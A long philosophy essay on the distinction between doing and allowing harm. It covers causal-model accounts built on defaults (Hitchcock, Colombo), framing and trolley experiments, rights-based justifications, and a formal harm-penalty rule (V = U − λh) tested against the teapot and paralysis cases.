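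The network connecting the assassin to the death is {*A*, *D*}. If we set *A* to its default of 0 and leave *B* at 0, then *D* = 0, which is also a default, so the network is self-contained. The network connecting the bodyguard to the death is {*B*, *D*}. *B* is already at its default, and *A* stays at 1 because it lies outside the network, so *D* = 1, which is deviant. This network is therefore not self-contained, and to explain the death we have to mention the poison, which lies outside it.

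Hitchcock's main claim is that within a self-contained network, people are strongly inclined to call one event a cause of another exactly when the second depends on the first. The network in the bodyguard case is not self-contained. He calls the death's dependence on the bodyguard "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is causation.

### Colombo's definition

Colombo turns this into an account of doing and allowing. When a harm depends on an agent's behaviour within a network, she does the harm if the network is self-contained and allows it if it is not.

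For the pusher, *D* := *P*. Not pushing and surviving are the defaults, and setting *P* to 0 makes *D* equal to 0, so the network is self-contained and he does harm. For the jogger, *D* := 1 − *R*, where *R* is 1 if he rescues the man. If running past and surviving are the defaults, setting *R* to 0 makes *D* equal to 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and he allows harm.

The definition also works when both men are at the same pond, because that case has the same equation as the case of the assassin and the bodyguard. The verdict stays the same if the modeller replaces *R* with *N*, which is 1 when the jogger does not rescue the man, because the default value of *N* is 1. The labels therefore supply what Hall argued was missing from the equations.

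They supply quite a lot, however. When a model has two-valued variables and a single link from behaviour to harm, the definition reduces to a comparison of two labels. If what the agent did and what happened to the victim are both deviant, or both defaults, the agent does harm. If one is deviant and the other a default, she allows it. The jogger's equation is compatible with either verdict:

| Default for the jogger | Default for the man in the water | Verdict on running past |
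|---|---|---|
| Runs past | Survives | Allows |
| Runs past | Drowns | Does |
| Stops to rescue | Survives | Does |
| Stops to rescue | Drowns | Allows |

Colombo needs the first row or the last. But it is natural to think that a man already going under will drown unless somebody acts, and Colombo says in her 2024 article that his death is then the more likely outcome. If drowning and running past are both defaults, her definition counts the jogger as doing harm.

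Hitchcock's remarks suggest a solution. He says that in a story in which Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. The default then depends on whether someone started the day alive or dead, and the drowning man started it alive. This gives the right answer for the jogger, but it is an odd way to apply a test about which states last by themselves, since being alive underwater doesn't last.

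### What is usual and what is required

Hitchcock lets either science or common sense determine the defaults, and the two can disagree. Most people regard staying alive as the default, but a physiologist might regard death as the default, because staying alive takes constant work by delicate systems. This doesn't trouble Hitchcock, since he thinks the equations already contain the objective facts about what depends on what. But the disagreement is a problem for an account of doing and allowing if the default and deviant labels are what distinguish the pusher from the jogger.

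Colombo thinks the defaults for human conduct come from expectations about what usually happens, such as there being oxygen in the air, and expectations about what people ought to do. The second kind includes expectations based on promises, rights, professional duties and manners. The two kinds overlap, because what we think people will do depends partly on what we think they should do. Where they conflict, she suggests that moral norms might take priority, but she leaves this to further work.

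The second kind of expectation explains why people who agree on the facts can classify a case differently. Suppose a doctor gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it. Someone who thinks doctors should only heal will treat not injecting as the default. The injection and the death are then both deviant, so the doctor counts as doing harm. If someone instead thinks the doctor's first duty is to follow the patient's wishes, they will treat injecting as the default. Only the death is then deviant, so the doctor counts as allowing it.

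Colombo counts this as an advantage, because the model shows what the two people really disagree about. But the second verdict is hard to accept. People can approve of euthanasia by injection without denying that the doctor kills the patient. Or suppose a police officer has a duty to shoot a gunman who is about to fire on a classroom. If duties determine defaults, shooting is the default and the gunman's death is deviant, so she merely allows him to die, which even people who think she was right to shoot would not say.

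A modeller could avoid that result by returning to Hitchcock's rule of thumb, which treats moving as deviant. The officer would then count as doing harm, but so would the doctor, whatever anyone thought about euthanasia. If the modeller uses the rule for the officer's case and the duty for the doctor's, she needs a reason for treating the cases differently.

Colombo agrees that breaking a duty is not enough to make someone a doer of harm. In her example, a bee stings Bob, who goes into anaphylactic shock, and a nearby doctor withholds the adrenaline that would save him. The doctor breaks a strict duty, but Colombo thinks the doctor only allows Bob's death. Parents who don't feed their baby also break a strict duty, and Colombo finds it reasonable to say they do harm. Let *H* be 1 if the help arrives and *D* be 1 if the victim dies. In both cases *D* := 1 − *H*, and the failure to help is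 deviant. To get both verdicts, a modeller must therefore label Bob's death a default and the baby's death deviant.

It is hard to justify this difference by what would happen if nobody intervened, since Bob would die without adrenaline and the baby would die without food. Colombo suggests that the more stringent a norm seems, the more readily people treat its violation as a sufficient explanation of the harm, and that they set the defaults accordingly. That may be true of people, but we were supposed to use the network to determine whether the agent's conduct is a sufficient explanation of the harm. A modeller who decides this first and then picks the labels fails the independence test.

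Colombo anticipates the complaint and grants that the value assignments may simply contain our intuitive understanding of what counts as doing and allowing, and that the model's explanation "does not run very deep". But she claims that the model describes how people use the distinction and makes their expectations explicit.

She also needs an extra rule for people who have nothing to do with a harm. The Queen of England didn't water the dead flowers, and they would have lived if she had. Colombo says that the Queen's behaviour is a background condition because it takes its default value. But if running past is the jogger's default, the same rule makes his behaviour a background condition, and he no longer counts as allowing harm. He counts as allowing it only if the modeller makes rescuing the default. The modeller must then also make drowning the default, as in the last row of the table,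 because otherwise the jogger counts as doing harm.

### Killers with backups and other hard cases

The definition has trouble with preemption because it requires the harm to depend on the agent's behaviour. With Hans as a backup, the death of Franz's victim does not depend on what Franz did, so under the definition Franz neither does nor allows harm. The network isn't self-contained either, because setting Franz's variable to its default makes Hans step in, which is deviant.

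The obvious remedy, Halpern's, is to hold fixed that Hans did not torture anyone. The death then depends on Franz within a self-contained network, so he counts as doing harm. Colombo accepts this for simple cases and would otherwise tolerate a few wrong answers, on the grounds that such coincidences are rare. But the remedy goes slightly too far, because it also applies to the man who never tried to save a swimmer and would have been restrained if he had. Once we hold fixed that nobody restrained him, the swimmer's death depends on his inaction in a network that is not self-contained, so he counts as allowing a death he could not have prevented.

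Smith and Jones are easier to classify. Smith does harm by drowning his cousin, while Jones allows harm by watching the boy drown. Colombo argues that people still hesitate over the pair because allowing harm usually goes with not intending it, and Jones intended it.

What she calls borderline cases have no settled answer, in her view. One comes from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland. A cart full of water is rolling downhill towards Bill, who will die of thirst without it. Sue puts a rock in its path, the cart stops, and Bill dies. Let *C* be 1 if the cart is rolling, *I* be 1 if Sue puts the rock there, *W* be 1 if the water reaches Bill, and *D* be 1 if he dies:

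*W* := *C* × (1 − *I*)

*D* := 1 − *W*

If the modeller treats the situation before the cart started rolling as normal, the default is that no water comes and Bill dies. Setting *I* to 0 makes *W* equal to 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and Sue allows his death. If the modeller starts with the cart already on its way, the default is that the water arrives and Bill lives. Setting *I* to 0 gives both variables their default values, so Sue does harm.

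Colombo says the same of the doctor who unplugs a patient to free a respirator for five others. If we start before the doctor connected the patient, the patient's death is the default and the doctor allows it. If we start afterwards, the patient's survival is the default and the doctor does harm. Colombo thinks some starting points are more natural than others, and wonders whether the one that makes Sue count as allowing harm is too far back, but she doesn't think there is always a single correct one. The poisoned teapot raised the same difficulty for baselines of inaction, where it seemed to be a gap in the theory, but Colombo treats it as a fact about the distinction between doing and allowing. People's expectations and verdicts converge when a story is familiar and detailed, but more than one set of defaults is reasonable when it is strange or leaves out what they would normally want to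 know.

This position is coherent, and it would explain why philosophers have argued about respirators for so long. But a theory can also produce two answers because it is missing something. Woollard found that ownership changed people's verdicts about barrier removal while everything else stayed the same. A fact like that might settle some of the cases that Colombo leaves open.

### From composite judgement to rule of thumb

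In her thesis, Colombo argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is morally relevant and that doing harm is harder to justify. Since moral expectations help determine the defaults, the verdict on whether an agent did or allowed harm is a "composite judgement" that already includes some of what matters morally as well as how the agent caused the harm. She left open whether this makes the distinction morally relevant in itself.

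By 2024 she was more definite, and described the distinction as a moral heuristic, a term she takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A heuristic is a shortcut that saves people from working through a problem in full. One of Sunstein's examples is the rule that we should punish betrayals of trust. Calling something a doing lets us condemn it quickly, since agents who do harm usually intended it, broke a norm or were mainly responsible for it. The shortcut can mislead us in unfamiliar cases, and in her view the distinction is not morally relevant in itself.

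The two positions use nearly the same causal model but have different consequences for the Doctrine. A shortcut is useful only while we lack the information it stands in for. Once we know what an agent intended and which norms she broke, the label adds nothing, just as Bennett's signpost is no use to someone who has already arrived. Yet the Doctrine is about cases where intentions and everything else are equal. Colombo's article still recommends keeping the judgement that doing harm is worse, other things being equal, in cases where people agree on the classification, but it is hard to see why if the distinction is only a heuristic.

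### The case against defaults

Some philosophers would keep defaults out of the theory of causation. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises Halpern's proposal to rank whole situations by how normal they are. Most of Nappo's objections also apply to Hitchcock's approach, which labels single variables instead.

In Nappo's first example, an automatic switch sends a train at random along a mountain line or a coastal line. The coastal line is blocked, but the switch points to the mountains and the train reaches its destination. It seems clear that the switch's position was a cause of the arrival. But neither position is more frequent, breaks a norm, or is the one the switch is supposed to be in. Following Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, Nappo calls the default status of such events "underdetermined".

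In Nappo's second example, the mountain line is blocked and the switch sends the train that way, but engineers clear the line just in time. It is unclear whether clearing the line is the default. It may be rare, which makes it deviant, but it is also part of the engineers' job, which makes it normal. Hitchcock's rule of thumb would make inaction the default, whereas the law may require them to act. Nappo then supposes that the engineers clear the line every day as a precaution. A normality ranking that treated their action as typical would imply that it did not cause the train's safe arrival, yet nobody's judgement about the cause changes. A modeller can always recover the right verdict by choosing a different notion of normality, but Nappo objects that she is then "reverse-engineering" the ranking from the answer. He quotes Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults bring in "complicating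 and unconstrained unclarities".

A variation on the first example tests Colombo's account. Suppose a driver comes to a fork on an unfamiliar road, turns left without looking, and runs over a man lying there. He plainly does harm. Let *L* be 1 if he turns left, so that *D* := *L*. On this account, he does harm if the default is a right turn but allows it if the default is a left turn. He must move either way, and neither turn is more usual.

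Colombo could reply that drivers ought not to run people over, which makes the left turn deviant. But if this is just the norm against doing harm, it is of little help, because a modeller would need to know that turning left does harm before she could label it deviant. Halpern and Hitchcock noticed the same circularity in rules against causing problems. The modeller might instead appeal to a rule that drivers must look before they turn. But if the driver looked carefully and the man was invisible in the dark, the driver has broken no rule and may be blameless, even though he still ran the man over.

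Cases like this also challenge Colombo's explanation of disagreement. She predicts that people will disagree about doing and allowing when their expectations are absent or in conflict, but in the fork case people have no expectations and everyone agrees.

Blanchard and Schaffer would rather restrict which models are fit to use than rely on defaults. But the simple models of the pusher and the jogger both seem accurate, so anyone who rejects defaults still needs another way to distinguish the pusher from the jogger.

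### The disease problem

If expectations determine how people classify cases, changing the description should change the classification. The most famous evidence that descriptions matter comes from Kahneman and Tversky's story of a disease that threatens 600 people. One group of 152 people chose between these programmes:

- **A.** 200 people will be saved.
- **B.** There is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be.

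Another group of 155 people chose between these:

- **C.** 400 people will die.
- **D.** There is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

A has the same result as C, and B is the same gamble as D. But 72% of the first group chose the certain option, A, while 78% of the second group chose the gamble, D. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect, though a smaller one.

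Kahneman and Tversky explained the framing effect by a shift in baseline. Saying that 200 people will be saved suggests a baseline in which everyone dies, so the outcome looks like a gain of 200 lives. Saying that 400 people will die suggests a baseline in which everyone lives, so the same outcome looks like a loss of 400. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they hope to escape a loss.

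The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued in 1998 that the experiment undermines the distinction between doing and allowing harm, though it was not about that distinction. On her reading, people think of a loss that depends on them as harm they do, and of a missed gain as harm they allow. Their sense that doing harm is worse would then be a by-product of their attitude to losses. Since rewording can turn a loss into a missed gain, she saw no reason to give that sense any moral authority.

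Kamm replied that the two distinctions are different, because losses and gains concern where the victim ends up, whereas doing and allowing concern how the agent contributed. Colombo illustrates this with apples. You lose your apple through something I do if I roll it down a hill, and through something I allow if I fail to stop it rolling away. If I divert an apple that was rolling towards you, I have done something, but you have only missed a gain. Kamm also argued that every option in the disease problem is a case of allowing harm, because the disease is what kills people. On Kamm's view, the correct baseline is that everyone dies, however the options are worded, and people who think otherwise have made a mistake they can correct.

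Colombo accepts the first part of the reply and rejects the second. In *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* (2018), she proposes that the wording changes whether people see an option as doing harm or allowing it, and that this reverses their preferences. People will gamble to avoid doing harm for certain, but they prefer certainty when they would only be allowing the harm. Her causal model can represent this shift by treating the choice of a programme as deviant in both versions and changing the status of the 400 deaths. In the first version the deaths are the default, so choosing A allows them. In the second they are deviant, so choosing C does harm. She adds that Kamm can dismiss the second verdict only by relying on her own prior account, on which doing harm means imposing on someone's body or possessions.

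There is little evidence for Colombo's explanation, as she acknowledges in her thesis. No survey had asked people in the disease problem whether they thought they were doing harm or allowing it. She relies on comments that participants gave to Jerwen Jou, James Shanteau and Richard Harris in 1996. One who gambled on B did not want to live with having "let 400 people die", and one who chose D spoke of "sending 400 of them to death" under C. These remarks suggest that some people thought in terms of doing or allowing harm, but not that this changed their choices. The first speaker gambled to avoid *letting* people die, whereas Colombo's explanation predicts that someone who sees only allowing will prefer certainty.

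The model is also problematic because Hitchcock limits his account to deterministic cases, and the alternative to each certain programme is a gamble. If the agent had not chosen A, the 400 would have had a 1/3 chance of living, so we can't simply say that their deaths depend on the choice.

Kamm seems right about how to classify the options. The programmes save some people and the disease kills the rest, whichever verb the experimenter uses. Colombo may still be right that some participants saw the options differently. She is partly answering a different question, since she wants to explain what people say, while Kamm wants to know whether it is correct.

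Jou and colleagues also found that the reversal shrank significantly when they told participants that the only cure came from a scarce substance taken from human organs and that there was enough for just 200 patients. Colombo takes this as support for her view that wording has the most influence when a story leaves its causes unclear. The result supports Kamm at least as well, because the extra facts made it obvious that the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths were parts of the same outcome.

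Judgments about trolley cases show a similar sensitivity. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. As Colombo reports, participants rated their agreement on a six-point scale, and they agreed more strongly with almost any statement worded in terms of saving than with one worded in terms of killing. People also approved more of diverting the trolley when they read about it after two harsher cases, such as killing a healthy person for his organs, than when they read about it first. In the experiment on wording, however, they judged diverting it permissible under both descriptions. The ratings also measured approval, which could change without changing people's view of who killed whom.

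### When moral judgement comes first

In 2008 Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published two experiments on how people classify conduct as doing or allowing harm. They tested whether condemning someone makes people more likely to say that he did the harm, whereas the usual question is whether people condemn doing more than allowing. In one story, a doctor disconnects a dying man from a respirator. Some participants read that he wanted the man to die with dignity, and others that he thought the man was not worth his time. The doctor's movements and their result were the same in both versions, but participants who read about the contemptible motive were more inclined to say that he *ended* the man's life and less inclined to say that he *allowed* it to end.

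David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues extended this work in 2020 with roughly 300 laypeople, medical students and medical professionals. Their stories varied whether the patient wanted to die. When she did, people tended to treat her illness as the cause of death and say the doctor allowed her life to end. When she didn't, they tended to treat the doctor's behaviour as the cause and say he ended her life. The pattern appeared both when he withheld treatment and when he gave a lethal injection.

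That last result fits Colombo's model very well. She had predicted that people who think a doctor should follow the patient's wishes would classify even an injection as allowing. As a description of how people talk, her account has better support here than in the disease problem. But consent might also affect whether people regard the death as a harm, and those who don't may avoid the word "ended" because it sounds like an accusation.

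Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland reported in 2014 that when people could say that an agent *enabled* a harm, they did so for some of the cases that philosophers have tried to sort into doings and allowings. Participants also distinguished enabling from both doing and allowing when they judged who owed compensation. If ordinary thought has three categories, an experiment that offers only two will make some cases look more disputed than they are, and so will a definition based only on whether a network is self-contained.

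If moral judgement does shape the ordinary classification, we should be careful about citing people's greater disapproval of doings than of allowings as evidence for the Doctrine. If people call conduct "doing" partly because they disapprove of it, this pattern will appear even if the distinction itself has no moral weight. Cases that nobody has to classify first provide better evidence. For example, we can ask whether the mountain rescuer may push a boulder towards one man to save two, and whether she may drive past him to save two, without using "do" or "allow" in either question.

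The distinction may still exist apart from the moral judgement. Football supporters see more fouls by the other team than by their own, but there are still facts about who tripped whom. Moral appraisal affected people's answers in stories about doctors and dying patients, where they were already unsure what to say. Nothing in these results suggests that people would say the pusher merely let the stranger drown if the motive were sympathetic enough.

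The comparison with football may be too favourable to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Disapproval distorts a judgement about who tripped whom, but it is part of judging that someone behaved disgracefully. Judging that someone did harm could be like either. If the meaning of "doing harm" is partly moral, people who consult their moral views before applying it are using it correctly, and if it isn't, they are making a mistake. Experiments showing that moral judgement affects what people say are compatible with both possibilities, so a modeller can't use them to decide whether to copy the effect or correct for it. A model meant to predict what participants will say about the doctor needs to include his motive. But a philosopher who wants to know whether he killed the patient has to decide whether his motive is relevant, which a survey can't establish.

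## Why doing harm should be harder to justify

An account that sorted every case correctly would still have to explain why saving two lives justifies leaving a man in the path of a boulder but not pushing the boulder at him. Most defenders of the Doctrine appeal to rights to explain this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot distinguishes negative rights (rights against interference) from positive rights (rights to aid). Interfering with people is usually harder to justify than withholding help from them. She connects this with her account of sequences by arguing that someone who interferes breaks into an existing sequence and starts a new one.

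This won't persuade a critic, because anyone who doubts that pushing is harder to justify than running past will also doubt that negative rights are stronger than positive ones. Quinn tries to explain why negative rights should be stronger.

### A say over one's own body

Quinn imagines a person trapped on a road that others need to use, under a morality that treats killing and letting die alike. This morality forbids them to run him over if he would lose more than they would gain, but only for that reason. What he wants makes no difference. Quinn argues that something is a person's own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. If others may kill or injure him whenever they would gain more than he loses, his body seems to belong to the community.

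Quinn describes a right not to be harmed unless one wishes to be. A flat ban on harming people would give them no say, because it would rule out even harm they had agreed to. He accepts that morality can't protect every wish, since people's wishes conflict, and argues that giving positive rights priority over negative ones would be incoherent.

Howard-Snyder replied that we could divide up rights in other ways, such as giving children's rights priority over adults', or rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half. These schemes seem arbitrary, but she thinks their rationale is no worse than Quinn's, because he hasn't identified anything about negative rights that makes them especially worth respecting. The half-body scheme is easy to resist, since it would give people little say over their legs. But she is right that Quinn has to explain why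 having a say requires protection from harm rather than a claim to be helped.

Woollard argues that something can belong to a person only if that person has two kinds of protection. Blair illustrates the argument with a car. My car isn't really mine if other people may drive it away or take it apart whenever they need to, or if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive it to work. In the first case, other people impose on me causally, because a chain of substantial facts runs from their behaviour to an effect on something of mine. In the second, they impose on me normatively, because morality requires me to use what is mine to meet their needs. The same applies to bodies. A constraint against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. Dividing rights by age or by body part would provide neither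 protection in full.

The permission to allow harm has limits, or the jogger could run on. Woollard thinks we must save a drowning child even if doing so breaks an arm, because such emergencies are rare and one large sacrifice leaves us in control of our bodies. She also thinks we must regularly give modest sums to relieve poverty. Doing harm is still much harder to justify than allowing it. In Blair's example, I may let a child drown if the rescue would kill me, but I may not push a child into a pond to save my own life.

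This seems a good answer to Howard-Snyder, and it gives the Doctrine a purpose that most people would recognise. It is less informative about how strong the constraint should be, since a man's body could be his own whether overriding his say over it required saving six lives or six thousand.

Kamm first argues that someone whom an agent lets die loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, an idea that also supported the inaction baseline. She adds that the alternative to letting him die is interference with the agent, since the drowning man can survive only if the jogger uses his own body to save him. Kamm and Woollard appeal to similar considerations, but Kamm gives moral weight directly to these two features.

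### Smith, Jones and a third cousin

An example from Rachels threatens all these arguments. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, and Jones watches his cousin drown. If killing were harder to justify than letting die, one might expect Smith to have behaved worse than Jones, but he doesn't seem to have. Quinn replies that blame depends mainly on motive and expected harm, which still seems the best answer.

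Kamm imagines that someone could bring the child back to life, but only by killing the man responsible. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. If she is right, the two men differ morally in what others may make them bear to undo the death, even if they are equally contemptible.

Scott Hill thinks Rachels didn't make the two cases alike, because Jones could either have killed his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith had no option of merely letting his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting him die. Hill judges this man to be worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But malice could also explain the judgment, because a man who kills a boy who is about to die anyway seems unusually malicious, and on Quinn's view malice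 increases blame.

Kagan also criticizes the Doctrine, but he objects to Rachels's inference. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, killing could still be worse in general, unless a factor that matters morally must make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. Kagan traces this requirement to the assumption that we judge an act by adding up the separate contributions of its features, and he asks why we should not, for instance, multiply them. He also points out that someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems much worse, and the same reasoning would then show that killing is worse than letting die. Kamm likewise holds that a feature can matter in one context and not in another.

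### What an agent has to notice

Two further arguments don't rely on rights. Samuel Scheffler argues that anyone who holds herself to moral requirements sees herself as responsible for regulating her own conduct. Regulating conduct is something a person does, so she already gives what she does special importance over what she merely allows. He adds that if morality required only that we make the best use of every causal opportunity, our conduct would matter purely as a means to good outcomes. This fits badly with blame, since whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming her would do any good.

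Scheffler is wise to claim only that we need some distinction of this kind. The jogger also regulates his conduct when he decides to keep running, and it isn't clear that the argument would justify his treating that decision as less his own than a push.

Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, offers a more modest argument meant to work even on Bennett's account of the distinction. We have a duty to watch for harm our plans might cause, and a driver who reverses out of his drive without looking has failed in this duty even if nobody is behind him. But nobody can consider every foreseeable consequence of a plan before acting, so the duty must be limited to harms that a normal person taking reasonable care would notice.

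Woollard argues that harm is easy to notice when it would happen if we carried out a plan and wouldn't happen if we didn't. Suppose a man plans to run along a path where a vehicle stands with its brakes off above a cliff. He will knock it over the edge if he runs past, but otherwise it will almost certainly stay where it is. Now suppose the vehicle is already rolling and he could stop it. It will go over the edge whether he runs past or does nearly anything else, so thinking about his plan wouldn't draw his attention to the crash. A runner who knocks the first vehicle over the edge without thinking has probably been careless in a way that a runner who fails to stop the second without thinking has not.

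This gives Bennett's distinction some moral weight, though not the kind the Doctrine claims for it. The argument concerns harms that are by-products of a plan and that an agent might overlook. The jogger has seen the drowning man, and the mountain rescuer knows exactly what the boulder will do, so neither needs help noticing the harm.

### A price on harm

The formal work represents the extra weight of doing harm as a number. To the measure of harm *h*, which compares what happened with what a default action would have produced, Richens and colleagues add a rule for choosing actions. An agent should maximise the expected value of:

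*V* = *U* − λ*h*

*U* is utility, and λ is harm aversion, the extra weight the rule gives to harm. If λ = 0, the agent cares only about utility. If λ is positive, the agent will do one unit of harm only if it brings more than 1 + λ units of benefit. In the medical example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

To apply the rule to killing and letting die, let each survivor count as 1 and let inaction be the default. Suppose *n* people will die unless the agent kills one other person. If she does nothing, one person survives and she does no harm, so *V* = 1. If she kills him, *n* people survive and she does one unit of harm, so *V* = *n* − λ. The rule permits the killing when *n* is greater than 1 + λ.

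| Choice | *V* if she acts | *V* if she does nothing | The rule forbids acting when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save two | 2 − λ | 1 | λ > 1 |
| Kill one to save five | 5 − λ | 1 | λ > 4 |
| Turn a trolley from five people onto five others | 5 − 5λ | 5 | λ > 0 |

If λ is greater than 1, the rule gives the expected verdicts about the mountain rescuer. She may not push the boulder at one man to save two, but she may drive on without freeing the trapped man. All three would die if she did nothing, so neither driving on nor stopping to free him involves any harm, and driving on scores 2 while stopping scores 1.

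The last row of the table is Kamm's example. Derek Parfit had argued that because we may turn a trolley from five people towards one, it makes no moral difference whom a threat is already heading for. Kamm replied that if this were so, a bystander with five people on each track could either turn the trolley or leave it. Clearly he must leave it. For any positive λ, the rule also requires him to leave it.

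The formula has more trouble with the ordinary trolley case. Many people think that a bystander may turn the trolley from five people towards one, which requires λ to be less than 4. In one of Foot's cases, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide and can reach them in time only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must not, which requires λ to be greater than 4. No single value gives both verdicts. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, later decided that he may not turn the trolley. She argued that few of us would turn it on ourselves, and that we are no more entitled to turn it on a stranger than to steal his wallet for charity. If she is right, a λ above 4 gives the correct verdict in both cases. If she isn't, λ has to vary with how the harm comes about, and something other than the formula must determine its value in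 each case.

Richens and colleagues leave λ as a free parameter, and even define a negative value for an agent who seeks harm. When they apply the rule to doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, they measure harm against a dose of zero and set λ to 0, 10 and 100. The best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day when λ is 100, and a dose that gives up only 2% of the benefit can avoid 90% of the harm. They consider a large λ appropriate because medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. The same rule would permit killing one person to save 12 if λ is 10, or to save 102 if λ is 100. Medical practice may be a reasonable guide to dosing, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these numbers to the other.

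Harm aversion also differs from caution. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 invested, with an expected return of $100, though the actual return could easily be much higher or lower. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variability never chooses the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return. On these figures, though, it still multiplies the investment by 20 unless λ is about 12 or more.

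Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. For example, a decision rule could avoid counterfactuals by giving a lower utility to deaths that follow treatment 2, but this penalty would be misplaced if a new version of the drug no longer killed anyone and the remaining deaths were all due to the disease. This is a good argument for representing causes in a decision rule, but it rests on the assumption that harm deserves extra weight.

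The formula would be just as sound mathematically with a different penalty. For example, a follower of Howard-Snyder's half-body scheme could add a second λ for injuries above the waist. The reasons for having a λ at all must therefore come from arguments like Woollard's and Kamm's. Kamm's fits the formula best, since measuring harm against inaction measures what the victim had without the agent's help. Quinn's fits less well, because he cares about the victim's say as well as the size of the loss. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion, but a doctor gives it to her anyway and saves her life. If her utility depends only on survival, the harm is 0, even though the doctor has overridden her say over her body. The modeller can include the refusal in her utility function, but a large enough gain would still outweigh it.

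The rule also adds up separate contributions, which Kagan questioned. Smith's score is 1 + λ lower if he drowns his cousin than if he spares him, while Jones's is only 1 lower if he fails to rescue his. Someone who thinks they behaved equally badly can accept these scores as measures of how much justification each man needed, but not of how wrongly he acted. Hill's third man gets the same score as Jones, because the boy would have drowned anyway and the basic formula assigns no harm in cases of preemption.

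### One person's loss and another's gain

The calculations in the table use a modified version of the published definition. Richens and colleagues define harm for a single person, whom they call the user, using one utility function. To apply the definition to a killing that saves five, we have to decide whose utility to use.

Using total welfare as the utility function gives the wrong result. If the agent does nothing, one person survives, so total utility is 1. If she kills him, five survive, so it is 5. The harm is then max(0, 1 − 5) = 0. Killing one person to save five would therefore count as harmless, and it would not be penalized at any value of λ.

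The modeller must instead calculate the harm to each person separately and add up the results. The person killed would have lived under the default, so the harm to him is 1. Each of the other five would have died, so the harm to each of them is 0. The total is 1, the value used in the table.

It often makes sense to set gains against losses within one life. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient, for example, has not harmed her overall. Quinn objected to setting one person's losses against other people's gains, because doing so treats the victim's body as something to be used for the general good. Adding up harms person by person is therefore a moral choice, which the modeller makes before choosing λ.

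### Doing one harm to avoid doing two

A penalty differs from a constraint even when the numbers are right. If an agent can reduce the total harm she does by killing someone, a constraint still forbids the killing, but a penalty makes it the better option.

Suppose, in a smaller version of one of Hanna's cases, that Agent poisoned a teapot this morning and two people are about to drink from it. She can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent person lying unconscious on a mountain path. If the default is that she did nothing all day, all three people would have lived. If she stays where she is, the two drinkers die and one person survives, so *V* = 1 − 2λ. If she drives, one person dies and two survive, so *V* = 2 − λ. Driving scores higher by 1 + λ.

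Increasing λ only strengthens the case for driving over the person on the path. Yet Hanna thinks it seems wrong to drive over someone even to save five people from one's own poison. The same problem arises when all the killings are still to come, as when Agent knows she will kill two people tomorrow unless she kills one today. Richens and colleagues state their rule for single actions but say it can be extended to sequences. A modeller who adds up harm over a sequence will get this result.

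She could avoid it by counting only the harm Agent does from now on. Staying put then does no harm and scores 1, while driving scores 2 − λ, so the rule forbids driving if λ exceeds 1. But then Agent's victims have no more claim to her help than drowning strangers do, which conflicts with Hanna's other intuition. The modeller would have to give separate weights to harm Agent does now and harm from her past acts.

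Making λ infinite, as someone who believes in absolute constraints might suggest, does not help either. An agent who counted all the harm she does that day would still drive over the person on the path, since one infinite penalty looks no worse than two. If she counted only the harm she does now, any chance of doing harm, however small, would outweigh any benefit, so she could never drive anywhere.

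### The paralysis argument

Even a modest λ may make driving impermissible. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should try to do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and use it to argue against the premises.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket, slightly delaying some drivers and speeding up others. If one of them conceives a child that day, a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act must alter about 700,000 days of people's lives before it has probably changed a conception, so one trip may not be enough, but it creates a significant risk of changing one. If it does, a different child grows up, drives, delays other people and has children of her own. Eventually people die in crashes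 that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, while others avoid crashes that would have killed them. You have no idea who these people are, and no reason to expect that your trip will cause more deaths than it prevents.

MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is very similar to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low total saves a life, a high total kills someone, and you get $1 for rolling. Most people who accept a constraint against doing harm would say you must not roll, because the chance of saving someone doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone.

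The rule *V* = *U* − λ*h* gives the same result. Suppose that a million people each have a 1% chance of a serious accident whether or not you drive, but that driving reshuffles who has one. About 10,000 people will have accidents either way. You harm a person if he has an accident when you drive but would not have had one otherwise. The chance of this is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so you can expect to harm 9,900 people and, by the same calculation, to spare another 9,900. The remaining 100 accidents happen to people who would have had one in either case. Utility is unchanged apart from your groceries, but the penalty is 9,900λ. Even if λ is only 0.01, the groceries would have to be worth as much as preventing 99 accidents to justify the drive.

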